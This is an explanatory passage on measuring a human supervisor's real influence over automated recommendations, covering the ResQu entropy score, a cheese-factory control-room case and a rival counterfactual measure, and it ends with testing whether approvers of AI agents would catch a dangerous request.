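The sum covers every possible action z, each with probability p(z). Entropy is zero when the action is certain and one bit when two actions are equally likely. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about the action that remains once the recommendation is known. The score is therefore the share of the original uncertainty that remains, which the model attributes to the person.

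Suppose an agent recommends releasing half of all software changes and holding back the other half. Before anyone knows the recommendation, the outcome has an entropy of one bit. If the supervisor approves every recommendation, no uncertainty remains once the recommendation is known, so the score is 0 divided by 1, or zero. The table shows the score when the supervisor sometimes reverses the recommendation, at the same rate for release and hold recommendations.

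| Recommendations the supervisor reverses | ResQu score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 3% | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 |
| All | 0 |

The last two rows show that a high score does not indicate good judgment. A supervisor who ignores the agent and tosses a coin scores 1. One who always does the opposite of what the agent recommends scores 0, because the recommendation still fully determines the outcome. The calculation also requires a record of what the agent recommended. If an analyst records only that the supervisor said yes every time, both entropies are zero, so the formula is undefined.

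The formula sometimes gives even the best possible supervisor a score of zero. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied it to a cheese factory in Israel. An alert signalled to the control-room operator that a milk container was empty and ready for cleaning. If the alert was false, cleaning would ruin the milk, at an average direct cost of 5,040 shekels. Checking the container in person took about 15 minutes and, if it was empty, cost 750 shekels in lost production.

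The alert was correct 99.975% of the time, and the operator's own impression about 90% of the time. Even when the operator believed a container still held milk, the chance that it did was only about 0.2%. Cleaning it would then cost an average of 11 shekels in ruined milk, while checking would cost about 748. The operator should therefore always follow the alert, and his score was zero.

The researchers then described a case in which an operator followed a false alert and destroyed 10,000 shekels' worth of milk, and asked five people at the factory who was responsible. The control-room operator thought the operator in the story had little responsibility. The shift supervisor held him fully responsible, and the finance manager, quality manager and production worker largely agreed with the supervisor. Five answers cannot show how common this attitude is, but they illustrate how an organisation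 may blame someone for the rare failure of a sensible policy.

Douer and Meyer conclude that promises to keep a "human in the loop" can mislead, because a person may have important duties and still contribute little to the outcome. One objection is that someone who can refuse an action matters even if they never refuse one, because their refusal would have stopped it and they may be there for the one case in thousands that requires a refusal.

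Another measure, which Douer and Meyer describe as a rival to theirs, takes this into account. It gives a person a score of 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of other things that would have to change before that person's choice made a difference. If one supervisor's refusal would have stopped an action, N is zero and the supervisor scores 1. If two people approved and either approval was enough, one person's refusal would have stopped the action only if the other had also refused, so N is 1 and each scores one half. Douer and Meyer object that this measure applies to a single past event whose details are all known, whereas a designer needs to know what a person will contribute on average.

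The rival measure is better suited to determining who could have prevented a particular accident, and ResQu to determining whether a planned role gives someone any real influence. Neither shows whether a supervisor who has approved every request so far would refuse a dangerous one, because the record looks the same whether the supervisor read each request and found it safe or never read them. An organisation that relies on such a supervisor can test this by occasionally inserting a harmless imitation of a dangerous request, as Anthropic did with its 1,053 testers.
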